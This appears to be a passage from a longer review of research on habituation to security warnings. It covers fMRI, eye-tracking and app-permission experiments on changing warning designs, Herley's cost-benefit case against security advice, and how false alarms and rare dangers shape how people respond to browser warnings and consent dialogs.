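Hospital records contain only clicks, but a group of researchers based mainly at Brigham Young University has tried to measure attention itself by recording brain activity, eye movements and mouse movements while people repeatedly see the same security warnings. The group has also tested whether polymorphic warnings, which change their look, hold attention better. Its laboratory evidence that attention fades is good, but the evidence that this leads people to behave less safely comes mostly from one three-week experiment with 102 students.

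### What repetition suppression is

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. Nerve cells that work harder draw in more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the difference in cubes of brain tissue about 3 mm across. The method locates activity quite precisely but is slow, because the blood takes several seconds to respond. An eye tracker can time each eye movement to the millisecond, but it does not measure brain activity.

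When someone sees the same picture twice, several brain areas, especially visual ones, respond less the second time. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression and treat it as a sign of habituation because the response shrinks with repetition and returns for a new picture. New pictures also help distinguish habituation from tiredness, which should weaken the response to new and familiar pictures alike.

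Neuroscientists disagree about why the brain responds less to a repeated image. Kirwan and colleagues describe two main explanations. In the fatigue model, cells that have just responded to an image need time before they can respond fully again. In the predictive coding model, the brain learns to expect the image and responds less because the image is no longer surprising. Some experiments support the second model, since the size of the drop in response can depend on how often people expect images to repeat, but both processes may contribute.

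The fatigue model doesn't fit well with the standard definition of habituation, which excludes sensory fatigue. Showing a new picture doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because it may excite different cells that are still fresh. A better test is to wait until the next day, when any tired cells should have recovered.

### A drop at the second showing

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped greatly the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. According to Techworks' *MRI shows our brain shuts down when we see security warnings*, 25 people recruited at a university each viewed 560 images in the scanner. KnowBe4's *Why your brain shuts down when you see a security alert* (2015), a blog post from a security training company, mentions a "large overall drop"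 after 13 showings. Both headlines exaggerate, because the response in visual areas weakened but did not stop.

The researchers also designed polymorphic warnings, which change their look. They based twelve variations on earlier research about warning labels and signs, and the scans suggested that four of these held attention best. One added a symbol such as an exclamation mark, another turned the background red, and the other two were animations that made the warning jiggle when it appeared or grow larger. The wording stayed the same in all of them. Brain activity declined less for warnings that changed in these ways than for warnings with a fixed look.

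A second experiment in the 2015 paper replaced the scanner with mouse tracking and also favoured the changing warnings. According to Temple University (2017), the group uses this method because someone who moves the cursor straight to the "Agree" button is probably not reading, while someone whose cursor wanders over the text first probably is. The measure is cheap and works on ordinary computers. But people also move more directly to a button once they know where it is, so a straighter path may partly reflect practice.

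Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016), in *Your Memory is Working Against You*, used eye tracking to measure attention to warnings. People unconsciously look less closely at a picture they have seen before, making fewer fixations (the brief pauses during which the eye takes in detail). In this study too, attention to warnings fell after a few showings and kept falling, but it fell more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance.

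Each of these experiments took place in a single session, which makes habituation look worse than it might be in daily life. Few people see the same security warning 13 times in an hour, and a night without warnings might fully restore their attention.

### Five days in the scanner

*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports a study that lasted a working week. The 2018 paper by Vance and colleagues describes the same participants more fully and adds the field experiment.

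Sixteen people aged 19 to 29 took part, but the researchers excluded one after a scanner fault. On each of five consecutive days, the other 15 lay in the scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each while a camera tracked their eyes. The images included 40 different security warnings, such as browser alerts about malware, each shown four times a day. For each participant, a random 20 of the warnings always looked the same, while the other 20 appeared each time in a different one of the four best variations. The remaining 100 images showed ordinary software, and 20 of them were new each day, as a check on tiredness. Participants rated how severe each warning was, which kept them engaged but is a different task from deciding whether to obey it.

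The average number of fixations on a warning fell 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Looking time fell 11%, from 2.35 to 2.08 seconds. The 2017 paper calls this a "dramatic drop in attention", which seems too strong, since people on the last day still looked at each warning for more than two-thirds of the time it was on the screen. But they had nothing else to look at, and their attention might fall further at a desk with work waiting.

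Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, each repeat of a warning cost about 0.254 fixations, so three repeats cost about 0.76. By the first showing the next day, people had regained 0.37, or roughly half. The net daily loss was therefore

3 × 0.254 − 0.369 ≈ 0.39 fixations

Over the four nights of the study, that comes to about 1.6, close to the observed fall of 1.75. Part of the decline persisted overnight, so brief fatigue in the responding cells cannot fully explain it.

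The brain scans also showed overnight recovery in visual areas and in a region at the front of the brain on the second, third and fourth days, but not on the fifth. This might mean that rest helps less and less, as the general theory of habituation predicts, but the evidence is weak. The brain data showed no significant downward trend in recovery. Vance and colleagues count the eye-tracking data as support, but their test statistic (a chi-squared of 2.64) is below the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

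Across the days, brain activity fell most clearly in the insula, a region that responds to threat and arousal. Some of this fall may have come from people getting used to the scanner, which can be unnerving on a first visit.

The changing warnings held attention only slightly better than the fixed ones. Across the week, the number of fixations fell by 0.115 with each showing of a fixed warning and by 0.091 with each showing of a changing one. Over 19 repeats, that is a drop of 2.2 fixations for fixed warnings and 1.7 for changing ones, so changing the look prevented about a fifth of the decline. Within a single day it prevented about a third. Attention to changing warnings did not recover more overnight than attention to fixed ones, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

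People also made fewer fixations on the changing warnings than on the fixed ones. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference was about 0.7 at the start of the week and about 0.25 at the end. The researchers explain that people cannot fixate on a warning while it is moving, so they compared rates of decline instead of totals. That is reasonable, but it means the eye-tracking data show only that attention to changing warnings fades more slowly, not that people look at them more.

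Fifteen participants may be enough to establish that attention to repeated warnings fades. In a pilot study, repetition had a very large effect (a partial eta squared of 0.7, meaning it accounted for 70% of the variation that other factors did not explain). The researchers calculated from this that even four participants would be enough. But the calculation doesn't cover the advantage of changing warnings, which is a much smaller effect. In the brain regions that showed fading within a day, the F statistic for that effect, a measure of the strength of the evidence, ranged from 15 to 30. For the difference between fixed and changing warnings, it ranged from about 3 to 7.

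Even those figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers searched the whole brain for regions where the two kinds of warning differed, then measured the difference in those same regions. This tends to exaggerate an effect, because the search picks out places where chance has enlarged it. The tests also seem to treat the data as nearly 600 independent measurements (15 people × 5 days × 4 showings × 2 kinds of warning), although measurements from the same person are bound to be similar. The brain scans are therefore good evidence that responses to warnings fade, but only suggestive evidence that changing a warning's look helps.

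### Three weeks of app permissions

Fading attention does not necessarily make people less safe, since someone might barely glance at a familiar warning and still follow it. The field experiment in the 2018 paper is important because it measured what people did on their own phones, at a realistic rate of about five warnings a day.

Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students that the study was about how people rank apps. They also said the store had no connection with the research team, so that its apps would seem potentially dangerous. Each weekday for three weeks, the store offered ten little-known apps from a new category, such as travel or finance, and the students had to install and rank three. They earned course credit and up to $40.

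Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app wanted. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Four were not:

- charging purchases to the user's credit card
- deleting photos
- recording from the microphone at any time
- selling web-browsing data

Students were told not to install any app that asked for one of these four, and that they might lose their credit if they reviewed too many such apps. They had to pass a short quiz on the four before starting. Adherence here meant cancelling the installation when one of the four appeared. At least one of the first three apps a student chose each day made a risky request, and any further app had a 50% chance of making one.

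The store randomly assigned each student to one of two designs. In the fixed design, the warning always looked the same, although the permissions it listed changed from app to app. In the changing design, its look varied at random each time. The researchers made 16 variations, half of them animated, including one in which the warning flipped over as it appeared. Students in this group saw a new set of four variations every four days. The researchers chose four days so that a new set would not always arrive after a weekend, when rest alone might restore attention.

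Of the 134 students who started, 102 stayed long enough for the analysis, 55 with the fixed design and 47 with the changing one. They saw 7,248 warnings, of which 2,695 contained a risky permission. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end of three weeks, students with the fixed design refused 55% and students with the changing design refused 76%.

The statistical model in the paper gives the speed of the decline. Leaving out overnight recovery and a small, non-significant difference between the groups at the start, it comes to

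ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.08 − b·n

where p is the chance that a student refuses a risky app, n is the number of warnings the student has already seen, and b is 0.027 for the fixed design and 0.012 for the changing one. After 71 warnings, about the number that a typical student saw in three weeks, the formula gives 54% for the fixed design and 77% for the changing one, close to the observed figures. The odds of refusing halved after about 26 warnings with the fixed design and after about 58 with the changing one.

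Rest seemed to help here too. The odds that a student refused a risky app were about 2.2 times higher after a break of a day or more, though the result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for improvement but not decline.

Habituation is one possible reason for the fall in adherence. Another is that students may have learned that the warnings did not matter, because no risky app harmed any of them. Vance and colleagues raise this objection and reply that it applied equally to both groups, yet the group with the changing design stayed much more careful. This is a good answer about the gap between the groups, but learned distrust could still explain the 11-point fall in the changing group and a similar part of the 32-point fall in the fixed group. A survey at the end gives some evidence against distrust. Students rated their concern about the four risky permissions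 at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They evidently still thought the risky permissions were dangerous, although it is easier to express concern in a survey than to refuse an app and find another.

Habit is harder to rule out, because changing a warning's appearance also disrupts automatic tapping, and the experiment recorded students' choices but not how closely they looked at the warnings.

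It is also unclear whether the changes themselves made the difference. In the scanner study, a changing warning could be red, carry a symbol or move, while a fixed warning did none of these. If some of the variations in the app store were also more striking than the fixed design, they may have worked simply because people habituate more slowly to strong stimuli. Adherence was equal at the start, which suggests that the changing design wasn't more persuasive at first sight, but adherence could still have faded more slowly because the design was more striking. A third group that always saw the same red, jiggling warning would have helped to settle this.

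The loss of the 32 students who dropped out may also have biased the results. If the changing warnings irritated careless students enough to make them leave, the group that saw those warnings would look more careful than if everyone had stayed.

The task also differed from ordinary phone use. Students were watching for four items they had memorised for a quiz, and more than a third of the warnings contained one. With real permission requests, people have to judge whether an app has a good reason to ask, and few have a list of requests to refuse. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how vigilance declines than of how often people would install dangerous apps in daily life. Still, it randomly assigned people to designs, lasted three weeks and found a 21-point difference in behaviour. No scan or eye-tracking result is nearly as strong as evidence that changing a warning's look can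 make people safer.

### When ordinary notifications look like warnings

If habituation to everyday notifications spreads to the security warnings that resemble them, people could be habituated to a warning before they first see it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether habituation spreads this way in an online experiment with 600 Americans.

Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a cartoon, and they believed that mistakes would reduce their bonus. After each picture, a notification in the style of the Firefox browser told them how they were doing, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. A security warning replaced the first notification for half the participants and the fifteenth for the other half, who had by then dismissed 14. The pictures seemed to come from live websites, and many participants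 took the warning to be real. One wrote afterwards that they "did pause for a second and panic".

The experiment used four imitation Firefox warnings that resembled the notification to different degrees. The percentages below are calculated from the odds reported in the paper.

| Warning | Resemblance to the notification | Clicked through when it came first | Clicked through after 14 notifications |
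|---|---|---|---|
| A site asks for the user's location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| A site asks to install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program file | Distant | 3% | 3% |
| Opening a spreadsheet that contains macros (small programs) | Distant | 13% | 8% |

People clicked through the two warnings that looked most like the notification far more often after the 14 notifications. This result is fairly solid for the location request but only just significant, on a one-sided test, for the add-on. The notifications made no clear difference for the other two warnings, but so few people clicked through the program-file warning in either position that the experiment was unlikely to detect a moderate change.

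People also responded faster to the location request when it appeared later, taking about 4.2 seconds when it came first and 3.1 when it came fifteenth. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a warning. Response times to the duck barely changed, from 4.2 seconds to 4.0, so general fatigue or haste is unlikely to explain the result.

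Response times give less support to the claim that the spread of habituation depends on resemblance. Responses to the program-file warning, which looked quite different from the notification, sped up from about 4.5 seconds to 4.0. Vance and colleagues treat this as no change, although they report a p-value of 0.021, which most researchers would call significant. Habituation may therefore spread more widely than they conclude, or participants may have become quicker at the task, a possibility they acknowledge.

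Some of what spread may have been a clicking habit, since participants had clicked "continue" 14 times under time pressure. Before the group's brain-imaging test, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues proposed in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings* that people learn a routine for dismissing notifications and carry it over to warnings. They suggested that replacing the button with a slider would break the routine even if the warning looked familiar. If that works, part of the problem is habit, and changing colours alone won't solve it.

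*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment. It finds that habituation carries over from notifications to security warnings, and that designers can reduce this by making warnings look different or having people respond to them in a different way. The paper also argues that the carry-over is unconscious, so it may happen even to people who can easily tell a warning from a notification when asked. These findings make the 2019 experiment's conclusion more credible, but they are a problem for the usual advice that all the dialogs on a system should look alike. A consistent look makes software easier to learn, but it may also make people more likely to dismiss important warnings out of habit.

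### Whether a weaker response means neglect

The brain may respond less to a familiar warning because it recognises the warning more efficiently. Readers, for example, recognise a familiar word faster and with less effort than a new one, without misreading it. Efficient recognition could also explain fewer eye fixations, so neither repetition suppression nor fewer fixations is enough to show that people are neglecting a warning.

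Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia (2025), in *When Tuning Out Helps*, develop this idea for warning labels on short videos that contain misinformation. They argue that people may stop reading the label but develop a quick, automatic wariness when it appears, and so "tune out the label but not the risk". They offer only pilot data, and unlike security dialogs, these labels don't require viewers to dismiss them before continuing. But the idea is plausible for any warning that always means the same thing, such as a stop sign.

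Greater efficiency is a less plausible explanation when a warning's content changes but its frame stays the same. In the app store, students had to read the list of permissions each time, because they could not tell from the frame whether the app wanted their photos. If they had only become more efficient, they would have kept refusing the risky apps, but with the fixed design their adherence fell from 87% to 55%. In an earlier experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which the 2018 paper cites, users saw a dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its text changed.

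The 2019 notification experiment also found signs of neglect. After 14 notifications, participants who saw the add-on warning were about 16 times more likely to say they had not noticed it than participants who saw either of the two less similar warnings. The figure is unreliable because each group had only around 60 people, but people who recognize a warning efficiently should still know they saw one.

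In their 2020 study, Kirwan and colleagues scanned 22 people, mostly young men, while they looked at 20 security warnings and 20 images of ordinary software, six times each. Activity in visual and frontal areas kept falling through all six showings, while activity rose in the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people's minds wander. More efficient processing would not obviously cause this rise, although it might free people to think about something else, particularly in a task this dull. Participants only had to press a button to indicate whether each image was common in their experience, and they kept doing so on more than 94% of trials.

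In the same study, images of warnings produced more activity than images of ordinary software in regions associated with threat, including part of the insula, but with repetition the response there declined at about the same rate for both. In some visual areas, the response to warnings declined a little more slowly. A warning's message therefore seems to draw extra attention at first but do little to slow habituation.

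As Kirwan and colleagues point out, the participants knew that the warnings were mock images unrelated to their own computers. Nobody in any of the scanner studies could lose money or files by ignoring a warning, and attention might fade more slowly if they could. The online and app store experiments partly address this objection, since people used their own devices and had some reason to believe in the danger, but those experiments did not include brain scans. No study has yet shown that the people whose brain responses or fixations decline most are also the ones who ignore real warnings, and the inference from scanner results to behaviour depends on that link.

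### How long the novelty lasts

On these figures, the changing design slowed the decline in adherence in the app store by a little more than half but didn't stop it. If the decline continued at the rate in the formula above, students who saw that design would reach 55% adherence after about 157 warnings, or between six and seven weeks at five warnings a day. This is a rough extrapolation, since the estimated rate is uncertain and habituation normally levels off.

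The three-week result also depended on new designs, because students received a fresh set every four days. Vance and colleagues suggest in the 2017 paper that designers need only rotate a small set of variations, which would take little effort. They base this on the five-day scanner study, where rotating four variations slowed the decline in fixations by about a fifth. Nobody seems to have tested the same four variations for months, or run any trial of changing warnings for longer than three weeks. Over a longer period, people might habituate to all four variations, or to the changes themselves.

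Independent replication is scarce. Anderson, Vance, Kirwan and Jenkins co-wrote nearly all the experiments described here, and the 2017 and 2018 papers report scans of the same 15 people. Other researchers found something similar in a 2007 laboratory study cited by Vance and colleagues. José Brustoloni and Ricardo Villamarín-Salomón randomised the position of a warning's option buttons, and users ignored the warning less often in risky situations. The researchers attributed this to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons also stops users from automatically clicking in the same place. The result therefore supports varying warnings in general but doesn't show why this works.

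## When dismissing a warning is reasonable: false alarms and rare dangers

The students in the app store experiment knew which permissions to refuse, so every risky app they installed was a mistake. Outside such experiments, no harm follows most warnings, and someone who dismisses them unread may lose very little. Some apparent habituation may therefore be a sensible use of time.

### Herley's case against security advice

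The clearest version of this argument comes from Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied it to security advice of all kinds, from password rules to browser warnings. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a small share of people fall victim to any one attack in a given year.
2. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, whether or not an attack ever comes.
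3. Victims mostly lose time, because banks usually refund stolen money.
4. Following the advice therefore often costs people more than the attack does.

In symbols, advice is worth following only if

C < Δp · H

where C is what the advice costs a person each year, Δp is how far it lowers that person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim. Suppose an attack catches 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user then loses six minutes a year, so a precaution that takes more than about a second a day wastes more time than the attack, even if it works perfectly.

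Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into typing their passwords. Experts advised users to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and again assumed that each victim spent ten hours clearing up, which gives an average of 2.22 minutes lost per user per year. Reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. For the 180 million American adults then online, that time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, compared with direct phishing losses of about $60 million.

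The ten hours is only an assumption, but it hardly affects the result, since each victim would have to lose 1,640 hours for the losses to equal the time spent checking. The minute a day matters much more. Someone who looked at the address for five seconds once a week, before logging in to a bank, would spend about four minutes a year, which is within a factor of two of the average loss. The argument is strong against constant precautions but much weaker against a brief check at a risky moment.

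Herley makes a similar case about certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot verify a site's identity. Nearly all of these warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, and the few that did used valid ones. Herley concluded that approximately 100% of certificate warnings were false alarms, and knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

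But as Herley notes, attackers went without certificates to avoid setting off the warning. A warning that deters attacks will catch few of them, so it will look useless if judged by the number it catches. If everyone ignored certificate warnings, attackers would have less reason to avoid triggering them, so one person can safely ignore them partly because other people heed them. Herley accepts that the false alarms are no reason to abandon certificates.

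### How often a warning is right

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a warning is the share of its appearances that are right. It depends on the base rate, meaning the share of actions that are in fact dangerous, as well as on the quality of the check that triggers the warning:

PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous actions that the check flags, and f is the share of safe actions that it flags.

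When dangers are rare, a check that most people would call accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, a check might catch 95% of dangers and flag 5% of safe actions, when one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings are right, so users would find that about 98% of the warnings are false alarms.

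| Check, with one action in 1,000 dangerous | True warnings per 100,000 actions | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of dangers, flags 5% of safe actions | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Catches every danger, flags 5% of safe actions | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Catches 95% of dangers, flags 0.5% of safe actions | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| Catches 95% of dangers, flags 0.001% of safe actions | 95 | about 1 | 99% |

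Catching the last few dangers barely changes the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are correct, because the false alarms come from safe actions, which far outnumber dangerous ones. When danger is rare, most warnings can be correct only if the check almost never flags a safe action.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth reading. In the first row, one in 1,000 actions is dangerous overall, compared with one in 54 of those that trigger a warning and about one in 19,000 of those that don't. If reading a warning takes 30 seconds and always leads to the right decision, a person spends about 27 minutes reading for each danger avoided. Dismissing these warnings by default is reasonable if the typical danger would destroy less than 27 minutes of work, but not if it would destroy a week's work.

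### When the harm is large or falls on someone else

The result for drug alerts is very different from the result for phishing. The national estimate for 2014 described earlier was one adverse drug event for every 293 alerts that clinicians dismissed. If spending ten more seconds on each alert had prevented all of these events, clinicians would have spent about 49 minutes per event prevented. If it had prevented only one event in ten, they would have spent about eight hours. Many hospitals would probably accept either figure to spare a patient a serious injury, although the time would have to come from other patients' care.

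Dismissing a warning can be reasonable for one person but bad for everyone taken together, because the harm may fall on someone else. When a doctor dismisses a drug alert to save ten seconds, the patient suffers any injury that results. A developer who saves a moment by approving a command unread may destroy his colleagues' work. Herley describes a milder case in banking, where American rules limit a customer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days, which leaves the customer little reason to be careful.

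This objection doesn't make the phishing advice worthwhile, because Herley's $60 million counts direct losses regardless of who bears them. The figure leaves out indirect costs such as customer support and damaged reputations, which Herley thinks worry banks more than the thefts themselves. But those costs would have to be enormous to justify taking a minute a day from every user.

Herley also argues that users understand the real risks better than experts, who tend to talk about worst cases. If 0.37% of users become victims each year, the harm to a victim is about 270 times the average harm per user. This is a fair criticism of much security advice, but personal experience is a poor guide to rare dangers. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who has approved 200 has an 82% chance of having seen no dangerous ones, and may conclude that there are none. Almost all of the average harm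 could come from a few disasters that most people never see.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

When one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer has an approval rate of 99.9%, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers who each see 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate | Detection rate |
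|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses ten at random | Most likely 0 | Most likely 10 | 99.9% | About 0.1% |
| Careful but nervous | 9 | 500 | 94.9% | 90% |

A reviewer who rejects only the dangerous requests has the same approval rate as one who rejects the same number at random. A reviewer who approves everything has a slightly higher rate, but even that difference can disappear over a short period. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 37% chance that a set of 1,000 will include no dangerous ones, in which case the perfect reviewer will also approve them all. The fact that doctors override nine alerts in ten, or that people approve nearly everything an AI agent asks to do, therefore doesn't show how good their judgment is.

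We can tell these reviewers apart only if we know which requests were dangerous. Experts can occasionally identify the dangerous ones afterwards, as the panels that judged drug overrides tried to do. But real dangers are too rare to give a reliable answer quickly, so the practical method is to place known dangers among the ordinary requests and count how many the reviewer refuses.

A test with 20 planted dangers gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If the reviewer refuses ten, the measured detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 73%. Planting even 20 at the natural rate of one in 1,000 would take 20,000 requests. Testers therefore usually plant dangers far more often than they really occur, as in the app store experiment. Reviewers may do better in such a test than at work because dangers are more common in the test.

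### Crying wolf and rare targets

People are less likely to catch a danger when it is rare, for two reasons. The first is the cry-wolf effect, the learned distrust described earlier. The PPV gives an idea of how severe this effect could be. If people responded to warnings at a rate equal to the PPV, and could not tell true warnings from false ones, they would act on one in 54 warnings from the check in the example. They would then stop fewer than 2% of dangers, even though the check would detect 95%.

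Weinberger (2016) argues in *A Week to Remember* that when a browser keeps showing a warning to someone who believes it is false, the browser loses that person's trust without making them safer.

The other is the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one. Screening airport baggage and reading mammograms are searches of this kind. The effect can occur without false alarms because the searcher inspects every image, much as a developer might inspect every command.

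A simple model shows why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose that each request gives the reviewer an impression of how risky it is, and that one can put a score on this impression. Safe requests score 0 on average and dangerous ones 3.29, and in both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses every request that scores above a threshold t. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

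t = 3.29/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 3.29

where p is again the base rate. If half the requests are dangerous, the threshold is about 1.6. The reviewer catches 95% of dangers and refuses 5% of safe requests, exactly like the automatic check above. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 3.7, and the same reviewer, with the same skill, catches only 32%. A lower threshold would catch more dangers but would add even more wrong refusals.

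A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss two dangers in three. The reviewer should use the lower threshold only if missing a danger is much worse than refusing a safe request. In this model, a miss would have to be 999 times as bad to bring detection back to 95%. A wiped database may well be that bad. But the reviewer then has to keep refusing requests that are nearly always harmless, often while a colleague waits. People may also search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything, which would reduce detection further.

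The two effects call for somewhat different remedies. Distrust should lessen if the alarm becomes more reliable and people have time to notice. But a reviewer who believes that dangers exist and wants to find them can still miss them because they are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so telling that reviewer to be more careful may achieve little.

### What people do with browser warnings

Browser warnings are a useful test of the argument because some types are nearly always right and others are usually wrong. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports responses to 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, mostly from ordinary users who had agreed to share statistics. Google's list of dangerous sites triggers the malware and phishing warnings, which have a negligible false alarm rate, while certificate warnings are often false alarms.

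| Share of warnings that users clicked through, 2013 | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people mostly heeded the warnings that were usually right and were far more willing to dismiss the others. This is consistent with people responding to a warning's reliability, but habituation would produce the same pattern in Chrome, where certificate warnings were the most common of the three. The warnings also differed in wording and layout, so the difference can't all be attributed to reliability.

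The gap between Chrome and Firefox in click-through rates for certificate warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite it, which would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users bypass warnings for some important sites, such as PayPal, and this difference could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Part of the gap may be due to chance or unusual users, since the Firefox figure comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings and from people testing an unreleased version.

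The sign of warning fatigue mentioned earlier comes from comparing Chrome's certificate errors. Users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised issuer, the most common error, compared with 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. The two errors made up 56% and 17.6% of all the warnings. About half of those who clicked through did so within 1.7 seconds for an unrecognised issuer and 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate.

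Besides habituation and distrust, Akhawe and Felt suggest expectation as an explanation. A site with an unrecognised certificate issuer triggers the warning every time, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate triggers a warning on a site that recently loaded without one. They doubt the explanation that unrecognised issuers appear on less important sites, because in Firefox the type of error made little difference to whether people confirmed that they wanted to proceed. But that comparison covers only people who had already clicked twice to get past the warning, and anyone put off by the error or by the importance of the site had probably left by then.

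Some people seem to dismiss warnings deliberately but mistakenly. Linux users clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. That might be sensible, because little malware targets Linux. But they also clicked through 34.8% of its phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no protection against a fake login page. Confidence in their own skill could explain both differences, while habituation doesn't obviously explain either.

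*Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) provides stronger evidence that people weigh what they know. The study examined 3,875,758 Chrome malware warnings from four weeks in early 2014. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new sites. The warning looked the same in both cases, so general habituation to its look cannot explain the difference. However, some repeat visitors may have clicked through a warning for the same site before, in which case habituation or habit could help explain it.

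In a survey of 1,397 people by the same team, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. Malware on such sites is rare, but they were wrong to distrust the warning, because attackers do break into reputable sites and this warning was almost never false. They treated a warning similar to the last row of the first table as if it belonged in the first row. Outside information could change how people responded. In February 2013, attackers compromised an advertising network, and malware warnings appeared on YouTube and ABC News. News outlets advised readers to heed the warnings, and the daily share that people clicked through fell from 15% to 8%.

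### Consent dialogs and app permissions

Research on consent dialogs gives more support to the view that people respond automatically. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to agree, the opposite of what social psychology would predict. People agreed more often when the dialog looked more like an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text people must accept before using software. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that years of licence agreements have taught people to accept such dialogs blindly.

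The experiment varied the design for a very large number of people, so it is good evidence that appearance affects consent. Whether people agreed without thinking is less clear. Someone who sees what looks like a licence agreement may reasonably infer that the software won't run unless they accept, while a button that stresses choice shows them that they can refuse. The researchers used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish quick reactions from careful ones, but a quick answer can come from knowing what such dialogs usually require, as with the one-second drug override. The result fits a habit carried over from other dialogs better than it fits habituation, since the experiment did not track how anyone's attention changed with repetition.

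A newer experiment, reported in Lin's *Designing Consent* (2026), tested repetition directly. American volunteers installed a browser extension that showed them cookie banners, which ask whether a website may track them. For a week, half the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour. The frequency made no significant difference to what they chose. But a week may be too short to affect people who have dismissed cookie banners for years, and participants could have kept making the same choices with less and less thought.

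The same experiment provides newer figures for Herley's calculation. Participants spent about 7.3 seconds on a plain banner and visited 54 different sites a week, so a banner on every site would take six or seven minutes a week, which Lin values at $4. When the banner had no design tricks, participants accepted all cookies in 61% of their choices during ordinary browsing. Someone who would accept anyway loses nothing by clicking without reading.

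Many people never decide whether to accept an app's permissions because they don't look at them. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps, when phones listed all of an app's permissions just before installation. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the list the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people in the laboratory whose attention the researchers could classify, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed, including two who had mistaken it for legal terms.

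Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Another participant had gradually lost her concern about location requests because so many apps made them. These accounts are consistent with habituation, since about 90% of apps triggered the warning and people saw it repeatedly. But the participants may instead have learned from experience that a request made by nearly every app is a poor guide to which apps are dangerous. Four people's recollections are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

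Poor understanding was at least as big an obstacle. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Many people relied on reviews, which were easier to use. 71% of survey respondents had looked at reviews before their last installation, and 22 of 25 laboratory participants looked at them during the study. Letting more knowledgeable users check permissions is a reasonable way to save time if enough of them do it. Felt and colleagues thought that the fifth of laboratory participants who noticed and broadly understood permissions might be able to protect the rest through reviews.

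### Asking people why they went on

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had heeded or ignored a real warning, at the moment they responded to it. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions, and concluded that designers would have to fix a range of smaller misunderstandings.

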